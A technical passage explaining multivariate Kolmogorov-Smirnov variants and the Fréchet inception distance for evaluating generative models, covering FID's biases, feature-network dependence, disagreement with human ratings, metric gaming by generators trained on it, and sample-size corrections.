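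Hagen and colleagues state that ddKS is a metric, which is true of their formal definition, where corners can be anywhere, but not of the version they compute. In the same example, the altered real set is only 0.01 from the original, and the original is 0.5 from the generated set. By the triangle inequality, which every metric satisfies, the altered set could be at most 0.51 from the generated set, but the computed distance is 0.99.

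### Dominating rectangles

Jacobs and colleagues use a simpler family of regions, which Peter Bickel introduced in 1969. For any point z, the dominating rectangle is the set of points whose coordinates are all at or below those of z. The distance, dKS, is the largest gap between the shares of real and generated data in any such rectangle. The corner z can be any point, not just a sample, but dKS uses only one of the 2ᵈ orthants around it.

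One direction is enough to ensure that dKS is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose two sets of samples differ. Among the points that hold unequal shares of the two sets, take the one with the smallest first coordinate, breaking ties by the second coordinate and so on. The rectangle with its corner there contains no other such point, so it holds unequal shares of the two sets and dKS is above zero. Jacobs and colleagues also prove this for distributions in general and show that dKS is a metric.

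Like ordinary KS, dKS stays the same under any increasing transformation of a column, such as a change of units. Reversing a column, for example by recording year of birth instead of age, can change dKS. In the example with every real sample at (1, 0), reversing the first column raises it from 0.5 to 1. Jacobs and colleagues consider one direction sufficient, but a user can compute dKS for all of them when d is small.

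An exact calculation still takes about Nᵈ steps. But a random sample determines the distance only to within about 1/√N, so there is no benefit in computing it more precisely. For two variables, Jacobs and colleagues divide each axis into slices with equal numbers of samples, count the samples in each cell of the resulting grid, and check only rectangles with corners on the grid. Running totals of the cell counts quickly give the share of samples in each rectangle. With about a million samples in each set, this method took 0.2 seconds, compared with 4.2 hours for the exact method, and had a similar error.

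They also prove that faster methods exist for three and four variables, though these are hard to program. The bound for four variables includes a factor of (log N)²¹, so for a million samples, ignoring constants, the bound is larger than the N⁴ steps of the exact method. They show that for more than four variables, a method whose time grows almost in proportion to N is unlikely to exist.

### Regions of highest density

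Harrison and colleagues avoid corners altogether by turning each point into a single number based on density. Their method compares samples with a reference distribution whose density f is known or can be estimated. Each point x is mapped to

ζ(x) = the integral of f(u) over all points u where f(u) ≥ f(x)

ζ(x) is the probability content of the highest-density region with x on its boundary, that is, the share of the reference probability located where the density is at least as high as at x. It is 0 at the highest peak and close to 1 where the density is low. Values from 0.95 to 1 cover the 5 percent of the reference probability where the density is lowest, whether in a tail or between clusters. Points in a small but tight cluster may have ζ well below 1, because the density there can be high.

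For a round two-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the density depends only on the distance r from the center, and ζ = 1 − exp(−r²/2). Points at distances of 1, 2 and 3 have ζ values of 0.39, 0.86 and 0.99.

If the samples come from the reference distribution, their ζ values are uniform between 0 and 1, because the region with ζ up to any value t contains a share t of the probability. The last step is therefore an ordinary one-sample KS test of the ζ values against a uniform distribution. Suppose a model produces a Gaussian with the right center but half the spread. Its samples are concentrated near the center, and a share 1 − (1 − t)⁴ of them have a ζ of at most t. The largest gap from the uniform distribution is 0.47, at t = 0.37.

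Once the ζ values are known, extra variables add no further computation, but finding ζ requires the density. Real data come without a formula for it, and estimates are least reliable where samples are few, which is where ζ is near 1. If the model has a usable likelihood, an evaluator can instead use the model as the reference and compute ζ for the real samples. For each real sample, ζ is then approximately the share of generated samples to which the model assigns a higher density. An excess of values near 1 means that too many real samples fall where the model assigns low density.

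Harrison and colleagues tested the method with 800 points from a tilted, elongated Gaussian, rotated by different angles from the reference. The table gives p-values, the probability of a gap at least this large if the points did come from the reference:

| Rotation | Both variables together | x alone | y alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 15° | 0.59 | below 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 30° | 0.007 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
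| −60° | below 0.0001 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The tests on single variables easily detected the rotation of 15 degrees, but the joint test missed it. The rotation of −60 degrees produced a mirror image of the reference with the same distribution in each variable, so only the joint test detected it. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend running both kinds of test.

Even together, these tests can miss a difference, because many points share the same ζ. Moving every sample of a round Gaussian along its circle to the positive x-axis leaves all the ζ values unchanged. Tests on the separate columns would catch that, but Harrison and colleagues constructed a density with a regular pattern of bumps and dips that matches the Gaussian in both its ζ values and its separate columns. With 100,000 samples, the basic test did not detect the difference. A refined version detected it by dividing the reference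 into bands of similar density and checking whether the samples were spread evenly within each band.

The mapping also needs a correction where the density is flat, because with a uniform reference every point would otherwise get a ζ of 1. Changing units from days to hours multiplies the density everywhere by the same factor, so it does not change ζ. Taking logarithms changes the density by different factors in different places, so it can change the result, which it cannot do in the ordinary KS test.

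### Regions from both distributions

The problem of shared ζ values appears even with one variable. For example, flipping the negative values of a standard normal distribution to positive gives a second distribution. The highest-density regions of the normal distribution are intervals centered at zero, and each has the same probability under both distributions. The KS distance based on these regions is therefore zero, although the second distribution has no negative values.

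*Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and Kalousis, 2024) uses this example, from the statistician Wolfgang Polonik, to explain why its generalized KS distance takes regions from both distributions. The flipped distribution's regions run from zero up to some value, and each has half as much probability under the bell curve as under the flipped distribution. The largest gap is 0.5, for the region containing all positive values.

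If the statistic uses regions from both distributions, a value of zero implies that the distributions are equal, provided that the regions are exact and neither density has flat stretches. The region where a density is at least λ maximizes probability minus λ times volume. If the two distributions agree on all of each other's regions, each one's region must also maximize this quantity for the other. The regions are then the same at every λ, and so are the densities.

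The exact regions are unknown in practice, and Falkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that finding them is almost as hard as learning the distribution itself. They instead train a neural network, called a critic, to assign a number to each sample. Each region is the set of samples whose number is below a given threshold, so the distance is an ordinary KS statistic on the critic's output. If the critic is imperfect, a distance of zero no longer guarantees that the distributions are equal.

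Falkiewicz and colleagues used the KS distance to train a GAN. On images that combine three handwritten digits in 1,000 possible ways, their model produced all 1,000 combinations, while a standard GAN produced an average of 808. A GAN trained with a loss based on EMD also produced all 1,000, so the experiment does not show that training with the KS distance covers rare modes better than training with EMD.

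### Choosing among the extensions

The methods differ as follows, for N samples of d variables. "Rescaling" means any increasing transformation of each column, including logarithms.

| Method | Approximate cost | Unchanged by rescaling | Zero implies equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate columns | dN log N | Yes | No |
| Peacock's quadrants | Nᵈ | Yes | Yes |
| ddKS, computed at the samples | 2ᵈN² | Yes | Yes, for the two sets of samples |
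| dKS (Jacobs and colleagues) | Nᵈ exactly; N log N approximately for d = 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Highest-density regions (Harrison and colleagues) | N log N after finding the density | Only for changes of unit | No |
| Regions from both distributions (Falkiewicz and colleagues) | N log N after finding both sets of regions | Only for changes of unit | Yes, with exact regions and no flat stretches |

For a table with two numerical columns, dKS is fast and has no obvious alternative. A table with twenty columns is too large for an exact calculation, but it has only 190 pairs of columns. At 0.2 seconds per pair, computing dKS for all of them would take under a minute, even with a million records. This would detect curved relationships and invented correlations that SDMetrics' correlation score can miss, but not errors that appear only across three or more columns.

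## Computing the Fréchet inception distance and choosing its feature network

A 256-by-256-pixel color image is a list of 196,608 numbers. EMD could compare two sets of such lists, but the result would mean little. For example, shifting a photograph of a picket fence sideways by one picket's width changes most of its pixels, though a viewer would hardly notice. FID avoids this problem by comparing Inception-v3 features instead of pixels.

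Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, a paper mainly about a method for training GANs. FID is named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who defined a distance between curves in his 1906 thesis, as Wu (2026) recounts in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*. FID is based on a different distance, between probability distributions, which Paul Lévy proposed and Fréchet examined in a study published in 1957.

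### From images to a single number

Inception-v3 sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. FID uses the network as it is, but takes its numbers from a layer just before the class scores. The calculation has four steps:

1. Resize every real and generated image to 299 by 299 pixels and pass it through Inception-v3.
2. Average each of the network's 2,048 final feature maps. A feature map is an 8-by-8 grid showing how strongly the network responds to some pattern in each part of the image, so each image now has 2,048 features.
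3. Calculate the mean m₁ and covariance matrix C₁ of the real images' features, and the mean m₂ and covariance matrix C₂ of the generated images' features.
4. Combine them with the formula below.

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2√(C₁C₂))

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so Tr(C₁) is the total variance of the real features. The square root of a matrix is a matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

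In an example with two features, the real features have mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 1, and the generated features have mean (1, 0) and variances 1 and 1. The two features are uncorrelated in both sets.

- Means: 1² + 0² = 1
- Covariances: (4 + 1) + (1 + 1) − 2(√(4 × 1) + √(1 × 1)) = 7 − 6 = 1
- FID: 1 + 1 = 2

FID also depends on how features vary together. Suppose both sets have mean (0, 0) and variances of 1, but the correlation between the two features is 0.8 in the real set and −0.8 in the generated set. Scoring each feature separately would show no difference, but FID is 1.6.

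Heusel and colleagues used all the training images as the real set and generated 50,000 images for the other set, which is still the usual number. The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that estimating it reliably takes far more than 2,048 images. With 2,048 or fewer, some combination of features always shows no variation in the sample, even if it varies in the model's output.

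To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged celebrity photographs in six ways, including blurring them, covering parts with black rectangles and replacing some with unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose with the amount of damage for all six. The Inception Score, an older measure that uses the same network but doesn't use the real images, sometimes stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction.

Most of this damage was easy to see. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues tested subtler damage by adding noise to the compressed codes from which a network reconstructs images. FID improved over the first few noise levels even though the images got worse.

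### How FID is related to EMD

FID is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two fitted Gaussians, or the lowest average squared distance that any transport plan can achieve between them. Unlike EMD, it squares the distances and replaces each set of features with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, write out the best plan. A point x moves to

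T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁)

where the matrix A stretches or shrinks the real Gaussian along perpendicular axes until it has the shape of the generated one. In the worked example, a point (a, b) moves to (1 + a/2, b), so (4, 0) goes to (3, 0) and (−4, 0) goes to (−1, 0). The average squared distance moved is 2, which is the FID. The average distance without squaring is 1.17, which is the EMD between the same two Gaussians.

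Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, use "earth mover's distance" as another name for the 2-Wasserstein distance. This can be confusing because the 2-Wasserstein distance in the example is the square root of 2, or 1.41, while the 1-Wasserstein distance is 1.17.

Because FID is a squared distance, it is not a metric. Three Gaussians with equal spread and means of 0, 1 and 2 have FIDs of 1 between neighbors but 4 between the outer two, which breaks the triangle inequality. Squaring also makes improvements look larger, since halving the FID reduces the distance itself by only about 29 percent.

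Fitting Gaussians makes the calculation feasible in 2,048 dimensions, but the features of real images are not Gaussian. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three standard tests of normality to the Inception features of 30,000 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. All three rejected a Gaussian distribution, with p-values of virtually zero.

The formula can still be used as a lower bound. The average squared distance of a plan depends only on the two means, the two covariances and the covariance between x and y under the plan. The formula uses the value of this last term that makes the distance smallest, so the true squared distance between the feature distributions can't be smaller. It can be larger, and FID can be zero for different distributions that have the same mean and covariance.

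### Choices that change the number

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured how much the details of the calculation matter. They scored StyleGAN2, a GAN, on faces and on cats, changing only the evaluation:

| Real and generated images | Version of Inception-v3 | FID, faces | FID, cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 5,000 | TensorFlow | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | TensorFlow | 8.31 | 12.42 |
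| 50,000 and 50,000 | TensorFlow | 5.30 | 8.25 |
| All and 50,000 | TensorFlow | 5.14 | 7.83 |
| 50,000 and 50,000 | PyTorch | 3.69 | 6.64 |

Repeated runs with new random samples had standard deviations of at most 0.13, so these differences are not due to chance. Smaller samples give higher scores because FID is biased. The neural-network libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch each supply their own trained copy of Inception-v3. Switching copies lowered the FID for faces by 30 percent, which a reader could easily mistake for progress in image generation. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say that comparable results require the official TensorFlow network.

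Resizing can also affect FID, because many image libraries shrink pictures without smoothing them enough first, which creates false patterns along fine edges. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite work by Parmar and others showing that the effect is noticeable.

The choice of reference images affects what FID measures. Researchers usually compare generated images with the model's own training data, so a model that copies its training images can get an excellent score. If the reference images come from a different collection, such as COCO, FID partly measures whether the model produces the same kinds of scene as that collection.

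The scale of the Fréchet distance depends on the feature network, so a distance is meaningful only in comparison with others from the same network. Yang and colleagues compared the ImageNet training set with 50,000 real validation images, which researchers keep out of training. The distance was 1.68 with the Inception-v3 network, 14.19 with DINOv2 and 0.04 with MAE.

An FID copied from another paper is therefore comparable only if the reference set, resizing, software, number of images and feature network all match.

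### What Inception features leave out

Only one linear layer separates Inception-v3's features from its class scores. Training did not reward keeping information that does not help distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes. FID is a standard score for models that generate faces, although none of these classes is "person" or "face".

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of a generated image most affect FID. They took the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and calculated how FID would respond to changes in the network's activity at each location. In portraits, the most influential areas were usually outside the face and tended to be where the network had detected an ImageNet class, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap. To check the maps, the researchers added noise to half the pixels of each image. FID rose more when the noise was in the more influential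 half.

They then showed that FID could fall sharply without any change to the generator or its images. For most datasets, they generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2 and adjusted a weight for each image to make FID as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 images, using the weights as probabilities. To check whether the selected images were better, they recalculated the Fréchet distance with features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions and never trained on ImageNet's classes.

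| Images | FID, random selection | FID, weighted selection | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

The weighted selections did not look clearly better. Images with high weights had about as many visible flaws as those with low weights, so the procedure had not simply removed flawed images. It may have brought some proportions, such as how often people wear bow ties, closer to those in real portraits. But the distance changed little when computed with CLIP features, which suggests that most of the gain came from details that matter mainly to an ImageNet classifier.

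The kernel inception distance (KID), which compares the same Inception features without fitting Gaussians, fell by 87 to 96 percent, so a different formula would not have exposed the problem.

This bias can also affect ordinary comparisons. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose discriminator uses a network trained on ImageNet, with a StyleGAN2 model that had a similar FID. Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces, and StyleGAN2 scored clearly better when the Fréchet distance was computed with CLIP features. Apparently, the ImageNet-trained discriminator had guided Projected FastGAN's generator toward the features that FID measures.

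Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for tracking a single training run and generally useful for comparing settings of the same model. They mainly warn about using it to compare models with different architectures or training methods, as published rankings often do.

### Comparisons with human judgment

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested the rankings using images they generated with 41 models trained on four datasets: CIFAR10 (small pictures of objects), ImageNet, faces and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at one image at a time and judged whether it was real or generated, giving 207,000 responses. Each model's score was the human error rate, the share of images that people classified wrongly, so a higher score meant more convincing images.

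No common measure based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate, except on CIFAR10. Images from diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the datasets and about as often as GAN images on faces, yet GANs often had better FIDs. A researcher who chose a model by FID in 2023 could easily have picked the one with less realistic images.

People in this test judged only realism, while FID also depends on coverage and proportion, so a GAN with less realistic but more varied images might deserve its better score. Stein and colleagues therefore measured the variety of images within each ImageNet class. By this measure, GigaGAN differed more from the training data than most diffusion models did, but it still had a better FID. Stein and colleagues also found that people did not mistake unusual real images for generated ones.

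Replacing the feature network largely removed the disagreement. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2, which was trained without labels on a large and varied collection of images. The choice of distance mattered much less, because Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the models almost identically when computed from the same features.

Even with DINOv2 features, the Fréchet distance is not a good measure of coverage. One diffusion model had a setting that made its images more realistic but less varied. The distance with DINOv2 features got worse under this setting, but the model still scored very well. Stein and colleagues conclude that the score depends more on realism than on diversity.

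Jayasumana and colleagues found an even clearer conflict between the Fréchet inception distance and human judgment in Muse, a text-to-image model that starts with a rough image and refines it in steps. They compared the full process, with 24 basic steps and 8 steps that add resolution, with a shortened one that had 20 and 3. Both versions used the same 1,633 prompts and the same random starting points, so the paired images differed mainly in quality. Three people rated each pair.

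| | Full process | Shortened process |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID gave a better score to the version that raters almost always rejected. CMMD, the measure that Jayasumana and colleagues propose, ranked the versions as the raters did. It uses CLIP features and a kernel distance, so it differs from FID in both the network and the formula. KID also uses a kernel distance, but with Inception features, and it ranked the versions incorrectly, as FID did. This suggests that the features are the main cause of the error, although CMMD and KID use different kernels. The experiment covers only one model and one way of making its images worse, so it does not show how often FID gets a ranking wrong.

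### The effect of the reference images

A better feature network does not remove every disagreement. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) kept the generator fixed and changed the real images. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model from 2022, with 15 to 50 denoising steps. Images made with more steps generally scored higher on ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences.

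As the images improved, FID improved when the reference was either of two collections of faces, but worsened when it was COCO, ImageNet or Flickr30K, which are collections of varied photographs. KID and Fréchet distances with DINOv2 features followed a similar pattern.

Lee and Pak relate this to how tightly the real images cluster in feature space. They measure density by the distance from each image to its 80th nearest neighbor, and find that it accounts for 71 percent of the variation in the FID trends between datasets. However, they used only six datasets, and ranking them by density does not exactly match ranking them by how well FID behaved. COCO is denser than MJHQ-30K, but FID behaved worse on COCO.

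They also compared FID with precision, which checks whether generated images fall near real ones, and recall, which checks whether real images fall near generated ones. FID followed precision closely on faces, but it followed recall more closely on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30K. FID can therefore reflect mainly realism on one dataset and mainly coverage on another.

Lee and Kim looked for the cause for COCO. Their method splits the Fréchet distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. The contribution from a unit vector w is the average squared distance that the best plan moves points along w. The contributions from any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the full distance. In the worked example with two features, the first feature contributes 2 and the second contributes 0.

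With 50 denoising steps, Stable Diffusion's FID against COCO was 14.6, and one of 2,048 feature directions accounted for 24 percent of it. Using CLIP, Lee and Kim linked this direction mainly to simplicity of composition, though the label is approximate because concepts such as depth of field also played a part. COCO has many cluttered scenes with several objects, while Stable Diffusion tends to produce a single clear subject. As the number of steps increased, the images moved further in this direction, and this shift accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID.

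In this case, the rise in FID correctly reflected that the generated images were becoming less like COCO as a set. Individual images were still improving, which ImageReward captured because it scores images one at a time and ignores how often each kind of scene appears. The rise in FID matters only if the user wants images that resemble COCO.

### Averaging over six networks

Yang and colleagues reduce the dependence on Inception-v3 by using several networks. Since raw distances differ so much in scale, they divide each one by the distance for real validation images:

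FDr = Fréchet distance from generated to training images ÷ Fréchet distance from validation to training images

Real validation images have a ratio of exactly 1. FDr⁶ is the average ratio over six networks:

- **Inception-v3**
- **ConvNeXt-v2**, a newer network of the same general type
- **DINOv2**
- **MAE**, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images
- **SigLIP2**, which learned from images and text
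- **CLIP**

The generator pMF-H has a ratio of 1.37 with Inception-v3, which makes it look almost as good as real images. But its ratio is 15.33 with SigLIP2, and the average over all six networks is 6.87.

For pMF-H, SigLIP2 and CLIP contribute about two thirds of the average, so they largely determine its score. The ratios compare squared distances, so a ratio of 4 corresponds to twice the distance. All six distances are still based on fitted Gaussians. Yang and colleagues present FDr⁶ as more robust than FID alone, but not as a replacement for human evaluation.

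### Training a generator to lower its FID

For years, researchers used FID to choose between models but rarely to train them. It can in principle serve as a training loss, because every part of its formula is differentiable. But a reliable FID needs about 50,000 images, and a training step typically handles about 1,000 or fewer. When Yang and colleagues trained a small generator using the distance calculated from each batch of 1,024 images alone, its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

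They keep running averages of the features and of the products of pairs of features, and calculate the mean and covariance from these. After each batch, the new average is 99.9 percent of the old one plus 0.1 percent of the batch's average. The distance therefore reflects many earlier images, but the computer only has to calculate how to improve the current batch. With this method, the small generator's FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81.

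The method can produce real improvements. JiT-L, a diffusion model, normally passes an image through its network 200 times. With one pass, it initially produced noise-like images with an FID of 292. After training on distances from Inception-v3, MAE and SigLIP2 together, it produced good images in one pass, with an FID of 0.77.

But training on Inception features alone can improve FID while making the images worse by other measures. The table gives the ratios that Yang and colleagues found for two large generators:

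| Generator | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-v2 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H, original | 1.37 | 1.15 | 5.43 | 6.25 | 15.33 | 11.68 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H, trained on Inception-v3 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 3.58 | 3.42 | 10.81 | 10.27 | 4.86 |
| pMF-H, trained on three networks | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.74 | 0.35 | 2.46 | 5.77 | 1.89 |
| JiT-H, original | 1.18 | 2.52 | 4.28 | 5.65 | 11.91 | 20.40 | 7.66 |
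| JiT-H, trained on Inception-v3 | 0.43 | 1.92 | 5.39 | 13.21 | 20.70 | 19.44 | 10.18 |
| JiT-H, trained on three networks | 0.45 | 0.86 | 2.10 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 10.37 | 2.65 |

Training on Inception-v3 improved pMF-H's results with every network. For JiT-H, the Inception ratio fell by almost two thirds, but the MAE ratio more than doubled and FDr⁶ got worse. The original JiT-H had an advantage in this comparison because it used 200 passes per image, while the trained versions used one. Even so, FID alone would have shown only a large improvement.

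Training on three networks gave much better averages, but these overstate the fit because half of the networks in FDr⁶ had also been training targets. CLIP had not, and in its feature space the squared Fréchet distance from the training images was still 5.77 times as large for the best version of pMF-H as for real validation images.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this problem "Fréchet hacking". They froze a generator and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern was clearly visible, yet FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. They also tracked a generator as it trained on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4 percent while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5 percent.

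As a remedy, Gao and colleagues add another feature network that keeps learning during training. It is trained to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, while the generator is trained to reduce it, much as in a GAN. To stop the network from increasing the distance by multiplying all its features by a large number, they rescale the features so that those of the real images always have the same spread. This method reduced FDr⁶ by 38 percent for one generator and 32 percent for another.

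### Scoring better than real images

The ImageNet validation images have an FID of 1.68 against the training images. Yang and colleagues' best generators reach 0.72, and several earlier models, none of which trained directly on FID, also scored below 1.68. These lower scores do not mean that the generated images are more realistic than photographs.

Part of the explanation is that the validation images are a random sample, so their mean and covariance differ slightly from the training set's by chance. A generator can learn to match the training set's statistics more closely than a random sample would. Similarly, someone who makes up a list of 100 coin tosses can include exactly 50 heads, the expected number, which most real sequences miss. The list may still be unrealistic in other ways, for example if it never has five heads in a row.

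The remaining reason is that people notice things the score leaves out. FID describes a whole set of images by the averages and covariances of 2,048 features, while a viewer can identify a single image as generated from a misshapen hand or an unnatural texture. Yang and colleagues showed this by deliberately training a generator too aggressively on Inception-based scores. Its FID was 2.09, close to that of real images, but its pictures had obvious flaws and strange colors, and its FDr⁶ was 50.66.

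They also asked 17 people to choose the more realistic of two sets of nine images from the same ImageNet class, and collected 2,929 votes. People judged images from the generators trained on three networks more realistic than those from the original versions. But they still preferred real validation images, which had a worse FID of 1.68, to images from the best generator, a version of pMF-H with an FID of 0.77.

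## Telling a real difference from sampling error

Even a perfect model would score above zero on EMD, KS and FID, because every comparison uses a finite number of samples. Suppose the real data are 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the model is another fair coin, also tossed 100 times. The numbers of heads in the two sets differ by 5.6 on average. If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, the EMD and the KS statistic both average 0.056, though the true distance is zero.

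The model's coin is as likely to give too many heads as too few, so the signed difference averages zero. But a distance has no sign, so the chance differences can't cancel. The average excess of 0.056 is the score's bias. The score also varies between repeats, here with a standard deviation of 0.043, the square of which is its variance. Averaging many repeats reduces the scatter but not the bias. Using more samples in each comparison reduces both. With 10,000 tosses per coin, the bias and standard deviation are ten times smaller.

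### Sampling error in EMD

With one variable, the sampling error of EMD shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For two sets of 100 samples from the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, EMD averages about 0.18. With 10,000 samples in each set, it averages 0.018.

More variables make the error shrink much more slowly. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, gives the known rates, which imply the following:

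| Variables | Error shrinks in proportion to | Samples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) log(1 + n) | somewhat more than 4 times |
| 5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |
| 20 | n^(−1/20) | about a million times |

These rates are upper limits, and sampling error can shrink faster when the data lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions. Categorical columns cause a similar problem. Six columns with three options each allow 729 combinations, and a sample of a few hundred records leaves many of them empty by chance. EMD then rises simply because different combinations happened to appear in each sample.

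The bias also depends on how far apart the true distributions are. If every generated value is higher than every real one, EMD is the difference between the two means, and chance errors can cancel again. Subtracting a perfect model's score therefore overcorrects when the model being tested is bad.

### The threshold for KS

For KS with one variable, there is a general formula for how large a gap chance can produce. If two large sets of n and m samples come from the same continuous distribution, D√(nm/(n + m)) follows the Kolmogorov distribution, which *Refereeing the Referees* writes out in full. The probability of exceeding a high value x is about 2 exp(−2x²), which is 5 percent at x = 1.358. For sets of equal size, a difference is therefore significant at the 5 percent level if

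D > 1.358 √(2/n)

| Samples in each set | Average D for a perfect model | 5 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0019 |

With a million samples, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant even if it makes no practical difference. Testing many columns also causes false alarms: if a model reproduces twenty columns perfectly, on average one will still exceed the threshold. A simple remedy is to divide the 5 percent significance level by the number of columns.

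The threshold is slightly too high for data with many ties, such as lengths of stay recorded in whole days. It does not apply to multivariate versions of KS, which need a permutation test.

### Why FID's bias depends on the model

FID's bias is easiest to see in the distance between means. Suppose a feature has the same true mean in real and generated images, and a variance of 4 in the generated ones. The mean of N generated images has an average squared error of 4/N, so this part of FID is too high by 4/N on average. For a model whose feature has a variance of 1, the excess is only 1/N. The covariance part is also biased, and it requires estimating about two million numbers.

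Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the total bias is approximately K/N, where K depends on the generator. Giving every model the same number of images therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. An invented example shows how the ranking can change:

| Generated images | Model A: 10.0 + 30,000/N | Model B: 10.2 + 15,000/N |
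|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| 50,000 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| 150,000 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 10.2 |

The better of two models can get the worse score at the usual 50,000 images. Chong and Forsyth observed such a reversal between two GANs with the same architecture that they had trained separately.

They correct for this bias by extrapolation. They generate 50,000 images, calculate FID for 15 subsets of 5,000 to 50,000 images, and plot the results against 1/N, where N is the subset size. The points lie close to a straight line, and the line's value at 1/N = 0 estimates the FID for unlimited images, written FID∞. For example, model A scores 13.0 with 10,000 images and 11.5 with 20,000. Doubling the images halves the bias, so the drop of 1.5 equals the bias remaining at 20,000, and FID∞ is 10.0.

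Nobody can directly measure the FID for an unlimited number of images, so Chong and Forsyth tested their method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000. The predictions were accurate. They also made the estimates vary less between runs by feeding the generator evenly spread inputs, called Sobol points, instead of purely random ones. For StyleGAN, the standard deviation over 50 runs fell from 0.041 to 0.035.

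Straight-line extrapolation of FID fails when images are very scarce. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) extrapolated from 150 images, far fewer than the 2,048 features, and closed only 36 percent of the gap between the small-sample score and the full-sample one. The FID for a small group of patients can therefore remain much too high even after correction.

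### Estimating FID from fewer images

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, worked out how many images it takes to estimate FID, assuming that the features are exactly Gaussian and that the real mean and covariance are known. For d features and n generated images, the ordinary calculation has a worst-case bias proportional to d²/n, so n must grow with d² to keep that bias constant. The scatter is smaller, about √(d/n) once n is well above d. Extrapolating to FID∞ reduces the bias to d³/n², which is an improvement when n is larger than d.

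Chen and colleagues propose two further corrections. VALE extends the extrapolation by removing terms in 1/n² and higher powers, and gives less weight to the noisier subsets. RTD roughly estimates the covariance from some of the images, then estimates the remaining error terms from separate batches of the others. Its error is of the order √(d/n), and Chen and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general.

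They tested the methods on seven ImageNet generators. For each one, they took the RTD estimate from 300,000 images as the correct FID and measured how far estimates from fewer, separate images were from it:

| Generated images | Ordinary FID | FID∞ | VALE, second order | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
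| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

VALE with 10,000 images was about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. RTD was best at 50,000, even when FID∞, rather than RTD itself, supplied the reference, but it was useless at 10,000. None of the corrections took more than two seconds, so they use up almost none of the time saved by generating fewer images.

The results also help to judge Chong and Forsyth's advice never to compare models by ordinary FID. With 50,000 images, the error averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the seven generators. Most of the bias was therefore common to all of them and would cancel in a comparison. The remainder could reverse the ranking of two models whose FIDs differ by a few hundredths of a point, but is very unlikely to do so if they differ by half a point. With 10,000 images, the standard deviation was 0.13, so more rankings would be in doubt.

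### MIND

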